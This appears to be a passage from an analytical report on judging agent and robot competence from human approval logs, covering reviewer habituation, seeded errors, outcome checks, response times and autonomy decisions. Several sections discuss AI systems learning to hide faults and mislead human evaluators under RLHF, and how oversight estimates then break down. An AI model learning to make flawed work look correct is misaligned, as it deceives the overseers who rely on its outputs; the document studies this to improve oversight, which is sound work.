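In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those written by people in the same projects. By June, they approved about 29% of the human ones, and the agents' approval rate was 10 points higher. So reviewers had not simply become more lenient about all pull requests. But the comparison doesn't show whether the agents' code was good enough to justify the higher rate.

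*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) is a follow-up covering the same 400 reviewers, so it isn't independent confirmation. It reports no clear trend in approval of human code, whereas the first paper describes a decline. Either result is evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient in general.

The researchers also analyzed the text of 10,104 comments. If reviewers were paying less attention, their comments might become more repetitive or vague. Four standard measures, covering varied vocabulary, information content, references to specific code and requests for action, showed no significant decline. Average comment length was also flat, at 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers commented less often, but their comments seem to have been about as specific as before. This pattern is at least as consistent with the code getting better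 as with reviewers becoming habituated.

Yu and colleagues did find a change with a subtler method. They used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared each person's early and late comments. The average distance between them was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when the order of the comments was shuffled. A small neural network could use such distances to tell late comments from early ones somewhat better than chance. The researchers suggest using this method to monitor habituation. But a reviewer who moves to a different part of the project will also write different comments, and the method doesn't show whether the later comments are less careful.

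Neither study measured code quality, as both papers acknowledge. The follow-up names defects found after approval as the clearest test. Until someone runs that test, the data show that approval rises modestly with experience, but they don't show why.

Other research on code review is mixed. According to a summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), many pull requests from agents get no human review, but AI-written code that does get reviewed goes through more rounds than human-written code. A study of completed reviews can't detect when people stop reviewing, which is the most extreme loss of care.

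### Steady automation and rare failures

Psychologists studied the same problem long before coding agents existed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulator while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of the missed malfunctions than people whose system varied.

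When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very well regardless of the system's reliability. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other work to do, as a programmer does when a permission prompt interrupts a project. The experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, so it doesn't show directly that a better system makes people less careful.

The mechanism is less clear. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested whether more reliable automation makes people's minds wander more, and found no effect. With only 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

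A second line of research is about searching for rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare. The equivalent error for a robot operator is approving a bad action.

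*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, and the shift was large (1.8 standard deviations). Their ability to tell targets from other items, d′, did not reliably change. For operators, this would mean keeping their skill but relaxing their cutoff for approval. The cutoff given by the cost formula also relaxes, although people may relax theirs further than the formula justifies.

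The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Shifts were larger in smaller studies, which may mean some weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data, and early experiments with radiologists also gave mixed results.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, based on an experiment with 60 people. The difference matters because someone whose mind has wandered misses obvious dangers too. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because mind wandering should lower measured d′, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall. For example, if someone with d′ = 2 stops paying attention on 30% of trials and reports no target on those, their measured d′ falls to about 1.4. Both causes may contribute, in proportions that vary with the task.

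Telling operators how their decisions turned out might help keep them careful. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got feedback on their answers reduced their reliance on an AI system's unhelpful hints from 29% to 4%. Without feedback, reliance on these hints didn't change over time. Reliance on a helpful assistant that people could talk to rose from 65% to 100%, although nobody told them whether it was right.

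Yet Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial makes the rare-target effect stronger. These results are compatible because in both cases feedback teaches people how often to expect a problem. People learn to be suspicious of a poor robot, but if the robot is right 99% of the time, they learn that approving is nearly always correct.

Without feedback, the effect can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people broadened their idea of a category as examples of it became rarer. An operator who did the same would start rejecting actions they used to accept, so *b* would fall as the robot improved, and the approval rate would understate the improvement. In most search tasks without feedback, however, the usual shift was weaker or absent rather than reversed. The robot therefore can't correct for the effect by adding a fixed amount to *b* as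 it improves, because the sign of the shift depends on what the operator sees.

### Robots that learn what gets approved

The false-approval rate can also rise without any change in the operator. A competence-aware robot makes no progress when the operator rejects an action, so it learns to avoid proposing similar actions.

Suppose 20 of every 100 proposals are bad. Ten have visible faults and ten have hidden ones, and the operator approves 5% of the first group and 90% of the second. Overall, the operator approves 47.5% of bad proposals (*b* = 47.5%), so 9.5 bad actions get through. The robot learns from the rejections and replaces the visibly bad proposals with good ones. Its competence rises from 80% to 90%, but *b* also rises to 90%, because only hidden faults remain. The robot now proposes half as many bad actions, but the number that get through falls only from 9.5 to 9.

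A system that can shape how its work looks may also learn to hide faults. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using language models that are now several generations old. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with an automatic stand-in for the raters. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long texts, using two different stand-ins, and another to write programs. They then asked 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 students with programming experience, to judge outputs from before and after the training without telling them which were which.

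| Task | Approval rate, change in points | False-approval rate before | False-approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, stand-in trained for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general-purpose stand-in | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, and the evaluators did not get lazier. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote before training, but some passed every test afterwards. So *b* rose here because the work had become harder to judge, not because of trust or habituation.

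Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute the experiment. They found that the training code had cut the texts so short that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer, and that the stand-in raters never saw the texts. Because the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, it learned to sound convincing. When they fixed these problems in one of the three settings and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so they have not shown how these changes would affect the false-approval rate. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions.

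The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that cutting texts short is common in practice. They had deliberately withheld the texts from the stand-in because real people with little time can't check a long document either.

Both sides are partly right about a robot and its operator. The corrected experiment suggests that a robot will learn to do good work if it has enough information and the person judging it can tell good work from bad. The original experiment shows that a model can learn to mislead people when neither condition holds, and an operator with a few seconds per request often can't tell good work from bad. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained on actual correctness misled people much less often.

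More recent work supports one step of the argument, that tricks learned from an automatic stand-in also work on people. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) used feedback from simulated customers to train a language model to write product descriptions. Real people then preferred its descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The effect is small, and it concerns what people would buy rather than whether they would overlook a mistake.

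### Errors that every operator shares

A robot that learns from several operators gets the most approvals by proposing actions that all of them accept. The bad actions it still proposes are the ones that every operator mistakenly approves. The operators' errors therefore coincide, which violates the Dawid–Skene model's assumption of conditional independence, and the violation gets worse as the robot learns.

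In the programming data of Wen and colleagues, people's errors overlapped substantially even before such training. Two evaluators' ratings correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between two evaluators would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Most of their agreement therefore came from something other than correctness, such as relying on the same simple tests. A model that assumes independent errors would attribute all of the agreement to correctness. If half the programs were correct and evaluators erred equally often in both directions, it would estimate their accuracy at about 90%, when the true figure would be about 75%.

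People and AI judges can also make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). Some commands were evidently harder for both to catch. The overlap did little harm here, since 110 commands got past both, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent.

To see what shared errors do to the estimates, suppose that 80% of a robot's proposals are good and that training doesn't change this. Three operators each approve 95% of actions that look good and 10% of actions that look bad. At first, one bad action in ten looks good to all of them. After the robot has learned from their approvals, six in ten do. The operators' errors are independent in every other way. As with the icy crossings, the Dawid–Skene model will count every action that looks good as good:

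| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True competence | 80% | 80% |
| Competence the model reports | 82% | 92% |
| Each operator's true *b* | 18.5% | 61% |
| The *b* the model reports | 10% | 10% |
| Bad actions each operator approves, per 1,000 proposals | 37 | 122 |
| The number the model reports | 18 | 8 |

The reported competence after training is 92%, which counts the 80% of actions that are good and six-tenths of the 20% that are bad. The number of bad actions getting through has more than tripled, but the model estimates that it has fallen by more than half, because it treats the robot as improved and the operators as equally careful.

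## What seeded errors, outcomes and response times add

An approval log doesn't show how many bad actions an operator approves, because nobody has marked which actions were bad. A company can find out by showing the operator some proposals it knows are bad. It can also check how approved actions turned out, time the operator's answers, or ask a second person to judge the same requests.

### Seeded errors

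A seeded error is a deliberately wrong proposal that the system shows to an operator but won't carry out. If an operator approves 12 of 60 seeded errors, the estimate of *b* is 20%. We can estimate *g* in the same way, using known-good proposals.

Airports have used this method for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes software for US airports that inserted fake threats into X-ray images of real bags. The software recorded each screener's responses so that the aviation regulator could judge the security teams, and staff were to collect the results every three months.

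*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes current threat image projection systems, which project a stored image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item onto 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictional. If it was, they inspect the bag again without the image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who detect too few of these items, and some airports tie rewards or penalties to the results.

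Buser and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million projected threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, to find how many a screener must see before the score is reliable. Reliability here is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener.

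Reliability grew with the number of threats as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

In the first half-year, 93 threats gave a reliability of 0.7. A reliability of 0.9 requires 3.9 times as many by the formula, or about 360. By the last half-year it took 728, more than any screener saw, because most screeners now caught nearly all the projected threats and their scores hardly differed. They may have become better at the job or just learned to recognize the images.

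A robot's operator would also need time to see enough seeded errors. If an operator handles 50 requests a day and 3% of them are seeded, it takes 67 working days to see 100 seeded errors, and the operator's habits may have changed by then.

### Are seeded errors like real ones?

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 of these covert tests with the same screeners' scores on projected threats. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones. Scores on projected threats therefore helped identify the better screeners but overstated how often screeners found real items.

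Part of the problem is that some projected threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), professional screeners rated a sample of these images, and 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a bomb that appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested whether such flaws make threats easier to spot. Threats lying at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to spot, but this had little effect overall. Without these flaws, the miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

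For software agents, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes a similar test. A bank would occasionally show its reviewers a proposal that is materially wrong, block it before it has any effect, and record how many reviewers catch it. It would also track how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. The paper reports no results. The experiment in which testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands also used seeded errors, one per person.

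Seeded errors need to resemble the mistakes the robot makes now. In the earlier example of a robot that had learned what gets approved, six in ten of its bad actions looked good. Seeded errors that all looked bad would give an estimate of 10% for *b*, when the true figure was 61%. One remedy is to reuse the robot's real mistakes that someone discovered later, although this leaves out undiscovered ones.

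Testing also changes the operator. Airports use projected threats partly to counter the rare-target effect, so the measured *b* may hold only while the testing continues. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system shows no fictional item in it. Similarly, an operator who thinks every strange request is a test may see no harm in approving one.

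Seeding errors is also harder when the operator supervises a robot than when they approve requests. A request only has to describe a wrong action, but a supervised robot would have to start it. The company would need to use a simulator or seed harmless mistakes, such as a wrong turn in an empty corridor.

Some researchers use questions with known answers to exclude people rather than to measure their reliability. *Beyond Labels* (2026) reports dropping participants who failed any question with an unambiguous answer. That may suit a short survey, but an operator who approves only 10% of bad actions would still have a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten seeded errors.

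### From error rates to the robot's competence

With *g* and *b* measured, the approval-rate equation gives the robot's competence:

c = (q − b) / (g − b)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews how it works and when it fails.

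Claude Code's figures show how badly it can fail. Take q = 0.97 from its users and b = 0.864 from the testers. Nobody has published *g*, so here are several possible values:

| Share of good commands approved (*g*) | Estimated competence (*c*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 78% |
| 98% | 91% |
| 97.5% | 95.5% |
| 97% | 100% |
| 96% | 110%, which is impossible |

Lowering *g* by 2.5 percentage points, from 100% to 97.5%, cuts the estimated share of bad commands from 22% to 4.5%.

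The estimate is so unstable because the operator's discrimination is small. If g = 0.98, a robot whose proposals were all bad would get 86.4% approval, and a perfect robot would get 98%. Approval varies by only 11.6 percentage points across the whole range of competence, so an error of one point in *q* shifts *c* by almost nine points. If "97%" was rounded from anything between 96.5% and 97.5%, *c* could be anywhere from 87% to 96%.

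The formula for the variance of the estimate shows the same thing. Suppose the company has *n* ordinary requests, *m* known-good proposals and *r* seeded errors. Then

Var(c) = [ q(1 − q)/n + c²·g(1 − g)/m + (1 − c)²·b(1 − b)/r ] / (g − b)²

The effect of each of the three sources of error is inversely proportional to the square of the discrimination. An operator with g = 0.95 and b = 0.10 has a discrimination of 0.85. Reducing this to 0.116 multiplies each effect by 54.

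The formula also shows that when most proposals are good, errors in *g* matter more than errors in *b*, because *c²* is much larger than (1 − c)². Edwards and colleagues give an example with the same structure, a survey of pregnant women in East Africa in which 5.3% tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors gave an estimate of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance arose because most people in the survey were uninfected and an earlier study had checked the test on only 32 uninfected people.

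This makes known-good proposals more important for a robot than they might seem. Suppose c = 0.91 and we want uncertainty about *g* to add no more than two percentage points to the standard error of *c*. That takes about 140 known-good proposals with the careful operator (g = 0.95, b = 0.10) and about 3,000 with the careless one (g = 0.98, b = 0.864).

Seeded errors can be useful even without an estimate of *g*. If *b* is below *q*, then *g* must lie between *q* and 1, so *c* is at least (q − b)/(1 − b). With b = 0.864, competence could be anywhere between 78% and 100%. But if an operator has the same 97% approval rate and approves only 10% of seeded errors, competence is between 97% and 100%. Seeded errors therefore narrow the range for the robot's competence considerably when the operator is careful, but with a careless operator they mostly show that the approvals are weak evidence.

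The Claude Code numbers are an illustration, because *q* and *b* describe different people doing different work. Real mistakes may also be harder to spot than the seeded commands. If users approve 95% of real mistakes and g = 0.98, the estimated competence falls from 91% to 67%. If users are more careful with their own files and approve only 50%, it rises to 98%. Edwards and colleagues stress that error rates measured in the people tested must also apply to the people studied. An impossible result such as 110% reveals an error, but errors can also produce plausible results.

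### What outcomes reveal

A company can also see whether approved actions turn out well. This tells it the share of approvals that were justified, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls the positive predictive value:

p = c·g / q

Rejected actions usually have no outcome, because the robot never carried them out. We therefore have two numbers, *q* and *p*, for three unknowns.

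Suppose an operator approves 900 of 1,000 proposals, and 855 of these turn out well and 45 badly. Nobody knows about the other 100. Here are three of the possibilities:

| Bad actions among the 100 rejected | *c* | *g* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.5% | 100% | 31% |
| 55 | 90% | 95% | 45% |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 90% |

Outcomes determine the products c·g (85.5%) and (1 − c)·b (4.5%), but not c, g and b separately. They therefore can't distinguish the first case, in which every rejection was correct, from the last, in which the operator approves 90% of everything, right or wrong.

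The uncertainty about *c* is limited, though. The rejected actions could be anywhere from all good to all bad, so the possible values of *c* span exactly the rejection rate, which is 10 percentage points here and would be three with 97% approval.

If the operator approves everything and every outcome is visible, the operator protects no one, but the robot's competence is unambiguous because its success rate is *c* itself. A competence-aware robot that doesn't learn from outcomes ignores this evidence.

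To close the remaining gap, the company can try a random sample of the rejected actions in simulation. If it tries 40 of the 100 and 22 turn out badly, it estimates that 55 of the 100 were bad, which is the middle row of the table. The sample adds less than one percentage point of standard error to *c*, because the company uses it only for the 10% of proposals that the operator rejected.

Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983 for medical studies in which doctors check the diagnosis mostly in patients who test positive. Without the scaling from 40 to 100, the company would pool the 940 actions with known outcomes and estimate *g* at 98% instead of 95%, and *b* at 67% instead of 45%. Rejected actions would count for too little, so both approval rates would come out too high.

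The correction assumes that whether a rejected action gets tried doesn't depend on whether it is good. If engineers try only the rejected actions that look safe, they will conclude that the operator is too strict. The simulation also has to include whatever the operator was worried about. A simulation without black ice will show an icy crossing going well, so a correct rejection will look like a mistake.

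Outcomes are least useful in three situations:

- Harm may be delayed. If a software agent deletes a backup, nobody may notice until they need it.
- Harm may be hidden. If people notice only half of a robot's failures, a robot with 80% competence and an operator who approves everything will appear to have 90%.
- Harm may be too serious to learn from by experience. A thousand approved actions without a serious accident are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an accident rate of 3 in 1,000.

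These are also the situations in which a company most needs an operator, so it can't rely on outcomes alone to judge whether the operator is paying attention.

### How long the operator takes

Operators' response times are free to collect. Psychologists often model them with a *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person collects noisy evidence until it is strong enough for one answer or the other. Let *U* be the value of letting an action proceed minus the value of blocking it, as before, and let *a* be the amount of evidence the person requires. Then

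P(approve) = σ(2a·U)

average decision time = (a/U)·tanh(a·U)

The first equation is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 2a. Under the second, people decide quickly if the answer is clear (*U* is far from zero) or if they require little evidence (*a* is small).

Response times help separate β from U, because choices alone reveal only the product β·U. Suppose one operator has a = 1.5 and U = 1, and another has a = 0.5 and U = 3. Both approve 95% of the time, but the second decides nine times as fast. Response times therefore show that the first operator is being cautious about a minor matter and the second hasty about a major one. If we count an approval as +1 and a rejection as −1, the average answer divided by the average time is U/a. Choices give a·U, and the two values together determine a and U. This works only if everyone's evidence is equally noisy, which the model assumes.

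Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used this ratio to learn people's preferences. They fitted the model to three data sets of real choices and response times, then simulated a program that had to find each person's favorite option within a fixed amount of time. The program made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices, especially when preferences were strong. If someone nearly always makes the same choice, further choices add little information about how strongly they prefer it, but their response times still do. The decisions in a log with 97% approvals vary just as little.

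Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, proved a more general result. When value is a weighted sum of features, the error of a method that uses only choices grows exponentially with the size of the weights, while the error of a method that also uses response times grows only polynomially. All the response times in their experiments, including a test on real images, were simulated from the drift-diffusion model, so the experiments don't show that real people's response times are as informative.

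Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested their method on both simulated and real response times. It assumes only that a person answers faster when their preference is stronger, so it compares times only within each person. With simulated times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match the accuracy of a method that used choices alone. It did poorly with times from real people comparing AI-written answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this was because the annotators also had to rate and explain their choices, which took up much of the recorded time.

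A more basic problem with approvals is that these models assume the person looked at the options. A very fast approval therefore counts as strong support, although it could equally come from someone who didn't read the request.

One way to tell the difference, though not a reliable one, is to check whether the operator slows down for difficult requests. An operator who spends the same time on every request may not be judging any of them. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three people scored each item and took nearly one standard deviation longer when they disagreed than when they were unanimous. But in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking an AI system's suggestions spent 54 seconds on wrong ones and 55 on right ones, yet they corrected 82% of errors such as confused digits.

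Speed alone is not a reliable sign of quality either. Annotators in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but the changes in their speed didn't track changes in quality. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) kept the answers of one very fast annotator, a professional reader who worked at a steady pace. Dropping that person would have changed the results about as much as dropping one of several slower annotators.

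Everyone needs some minimum time to read a request. For *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a data set of image and video ratings, the researchers did the task themselves to set minimum times of 10 seconds for an image and 30 for a video. They flagged any rater who was faster on more than 20% of items.

A minimum reading time can also give a lower limit for *b*. Suppose an operator approves 60% of requests faster than anyone could read them. If these approvals don't depend on the content, the operator approves 60% of bad actions this way too, so *b* is at least 60%. The main risk to this estimate is that experienced operators recognize familiar requests at a glance. Seeded errors can test for this, because an operator who is fast and good at catching them is probably skilled rather than careless.

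A long response time proves little, since the person may have left the room. One of the answers in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* took more than 24 hours. Li and colleagues suggest checking attention with eye tracking, which would cost more and could make operators feel watched.

### Blind second review

Finally, a company can have another person judge some of the same requests without seeing the first operator's answers, because a reviewer who sees an approval may go along with it. Two ordinary reviewers still leave too many unknowns, so the second reviewer should be an expert with enough time to get nearly every answer right. The company can then treat the expert's answers as the truth and count the operator's mistakes directly.

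This measures how the operator handles the robot's real mistakes, so it avoids the main weakness of seeded errors, but it requires much more review time. In an example from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains only about two defects. At this rate, an expert would have to review about 5,000 requests to see 100 bad actions. At one minute each, that would take 83 hours, whereas an operator could answer 100 seeded errors in less than two hours.

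Jarmak instead proposes reviewing equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items, then weighting the results by how common each kind really is. For a robot, this requires a way to find likely mistakes before the review, such as an automated check or the robot's own confidence.

Agreement between reviewers can also help with training. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among four annotators as a sign of how strong each preference was, and this raised their model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Their method also matched the usual method's score with about 30% fewer comparisons. But each comparison needed four people's answers, so this saves work only if a company is collecting several answers anyway.

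A smaller amount of second review can check whether seeded errors are realistic. Suppose an operator approves 20% of seeded errors. Out of 1,000 real requests, the operator rejects 50, and an expert finds that 8 of these were bad. If *b* is also 20% for real requests, the operator should have approved about 2 other bad actions. The expert then reviews a random half of the 950 approved requests and finds 6 bad ones, which suggests about 12 in all and puts *b* near 60%. The numbers are small, but finding 6 when we expected 1 is strong evidence that the seeded errors were too easy to catch.

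## How much autonomy to grant when both quantities are uncertain

A robot's owner usually has to choose a level of autonomy before knowing exactly how competent the robot is or how carefully its operator checks its work. The choice depends on what the operator's checking prevents, how much effort it takes and what the alternatives are.

### What an operator's approval is worth

Under prior approval, a bad action goes ahead if the robot proposes it and the operator approves it, which happens at a rate of (1 − c)·b per proposal. If the robot acts alone, every bad action goes ahead, at a rate of 1 − c. The difference is the rate at which the operator stops bad actions:

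(1 − c) − (1 − c)·b = (1 − c)(1 − b)

The same formula applies under supervision, where *b* may be higher. If a human does the task by hand, failures depend on that person's own skill, which approvals don't measure.

Approval also takes the operator's time and sometimes blocks good actions. Let *L* be the cost of a bad action, *h* the cost of answering a request and *w* the cost of blocking a good action. Approval is then better than letting the robot act alone if

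(1 − c)(1 − b)·L > h + c·(1 − g)·w

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to authorize an AI system, similarly expresses expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that it does harm despite the safeguards, times the severity of the harm. If every bad action that goes ahead does harm, these three terms are 1 − *c*, *b* and *L*.

Consider the two explanations of a 95% approval rate given at the start. Suppose a bad action causes a loss of 30 units, answering a request a loss of 1, and blocking a good action a loss of 2. A human can also do the task by hand, with a loss of 5 units and a 2% chance of failure.

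| | Good robot, perfect operator | Poor robot, careless operator |
|---|---|---|
| *c*, *g* and *b* | 95%, 100% and 0% | 50%, 95% and 95% |
| Failures per 100 proposals, with approval | 0 | 47.5 |
| Failures per 100 proposals, robot alone | 5 | 50 |
| Cost per action, with approval | 1.0 | 15.3 |
| Cost per action, robot alone | 1.5 | 15.0 |
| Cost per action, by hand | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Removing approval adds 5 failures per hundred for the good robot but only 2.5 for the poor one. An owner who compared only these two levels would therefore keep checking the good robot and let the poor one act alone.

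The poor robot should have less autonomy. Removing its operator changes little because the operator stops almost nothing, and with or without the operator, using the robot costs nearly three times as much as doing the work by hand. The owner could also find a better operator. One with g = 0.95 and b = 0.10 would cut failures from 47.5 to 5 per hundred, but would block nearly half the proposals, so a human would still have to do many of the tasks.

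### Five seeded errors

Suppose the owner considers the two explanations equally likely. The careful operator must be slightly imperfect in this calculation, because with b = 0 a single missed error would rule out that explanation. Let this operator have b = 0.10 and g = 0.995, which keeps the approval rate at 95%. The careless operator still approves 95% of everything.

Ordinary answers leave the odds even, however many the owner collects, because each approval has a probability of 0.95 in both cases.

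The careless operator approves a seeded error with probability 0.95 and the careful one with probability 0.10, so each approval of a seeded error multiplies the odds that the operator is careless by 9.5. Each rejection multiplies the odds that the operator is careful by 0.90/0.05, or 18. If the operator approves all five seeded errors, the odds are about 77,000 to 1 that the operator is careless. If the operator catches all five, the odds are about 1.9 million to 1 that the operator is careful.

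This test did not involve the robot, but the result still changes the estimate of the robot's competence, because a careful operator would approve 95% of proposals only if most of them were good.

These odds are so extreme because the calculation allows only two cases. An operator who approves 40% of bad actions would still catch all five seeded errors about 8% of the time. Without the two-case assumption, five catches show with 95% confidence only that *b* is below 45%. Combined with a 95% approval rate, that bound still puts the robot's competence at 91% or more, which rules out the poor robot.

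The owner learns less about the robot from five approvals. A good robot with a careless operator (c = g = b = 0.95) would also have a 95% approval rate, and its operator would be just as likely to approve every seeded error. After a failed audit, the owner therefore knows that the approvals are worthless as evidence, but has to check outcomes to find out whether the robot is good.

A mixed result may mean that neither case is right. If the operator approves three of the five, the odds favor the careless case by only 2.6 to 1, but that result is unlikely in either case. The operator probably misses about half of bad actions, and the owner should test more.

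### When an audit pays for itself

An audit is valuable if its result could change the owner's decision. If the two cases are equally likely, the average loss per action is 8.2 units with approval, slightly more when the robot acts alone, and 5.6 when the owner does the work by hand. Without an audit, the owner would therefore do everything by hand, which wastes the robot if it is good.

After five seeded errors, the owner would almost certainly know which case is true. They could then keep approval for the good robot, at 1.2 units per action, and stop using the poor robot, at 5.6. The average is 3.4, so the audit saves 2.2 units per action, or about 2,200 over 1,000 actions. Answering five extra requests takes 5 units. Writing realistic errors takes more, but the savings are large enough to cover it.

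If doing the work by hand cost 20 units instead of 5, the same audit would save only about 0.15 units per action. The owner would learn that the operator was careless, but the alternatives would be little better. A real owner could retrain or replace the operator, which would make the audit more valuable again.

Srivastava recommends measuring how much a safeguard helps cautiously, by dividing the worst plausible failure rate with the safeguard by the best plausible rate without it. In an invented example, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. Dividing the observed rates gives an estimate that 4% of the harm remains, but the cautious estimate is 41%. An owner who has seen an operator catch a few seeded errors should allow for a similar gap between the simple estimate and the cautious one.

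### What a clean record shows

Owners may also want to promote a robot because nothing has gone wrong so far. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive what such a record can show, for small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. For a robot with ten failure-free trials, the argument goes like this:

1. If the robot fails independently with probability *p* each time, the probability of ten clean trials is (1 − p)^10.
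2. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, so (1 − p)^10 = 0.05.
3. Solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259.

A robot that fails 25.9% of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of completing ten trials without a failure. After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Srivastava calculates that it takes 29 clean trials to show at this confidence level that the failure rate is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

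The bound does not mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 25.9%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes this point about the same formula and adds that the number of trials must be fixed in advance. An owner who waits for ten clean actions in a row will eventually see them. A robot that fails one time in five produces such a run after 42 actions on average.

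The trials also have to be independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that treating invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials can make the results look much more certain than they are. Counting ten crossings of the same quiet street as ten trials creates a similar problem. Someone also has to look for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a treatment reported as harmless to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

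Even a long and well-checked record applies only to the conditions under which it was collected. Suppose a robot makes 299 proposals under prior approval and no bad action goes ahead. This shows that (1 − c)·b is below 1%, but 1 − c itself could be higher. If the operator approves 10% of bad actions, up to 10% of the robot's proposals could be bad, and removing the operator could raise failures tenfold. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of how the robot would do alone when the operator is more careful.

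The rejections can narrow this down. Every bad proposal either went ahead or was rejected, so if the operator rejected only 2% of proposals, the robot's failure rate without the operator is unlikely to be much above 3%. If the operator rejected 15%, someone needs to check how many of those rejections were correct before giving the robot more autonomy.

### Guidance from 2026 on promoting agents

Recent guidance for software agents mostly recommends judging each kind of action separately. *When should a DevOps agent act without human approval*, a May 2026 article by Bala Priya C for people who run software systems, suggests tracking how often humans approve each type of action, how often they change it first, and how often the result is correct. An agent is ready for more autonomy if humans approve about 95% of its actions without changes, but needs improvement if they approve about 70% and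 make frequent edits.

Both robots in the example would reach the 95% threshold, but an owner could distinguish them by their outcomes, because half the poor robot's approved actions would turn out badly. The threshold is therefore dangerous mainly when an owner uses it alone or when failures stay hidden. Jarmak points out that the article gives no measurements to support 95%, and recommends reading approvals together with later reversals. If approvals and rollbacks (undoing a change after it has gone live) both become more frequent, the agent should not be promoted. Failures discovered late should count against the original approval.

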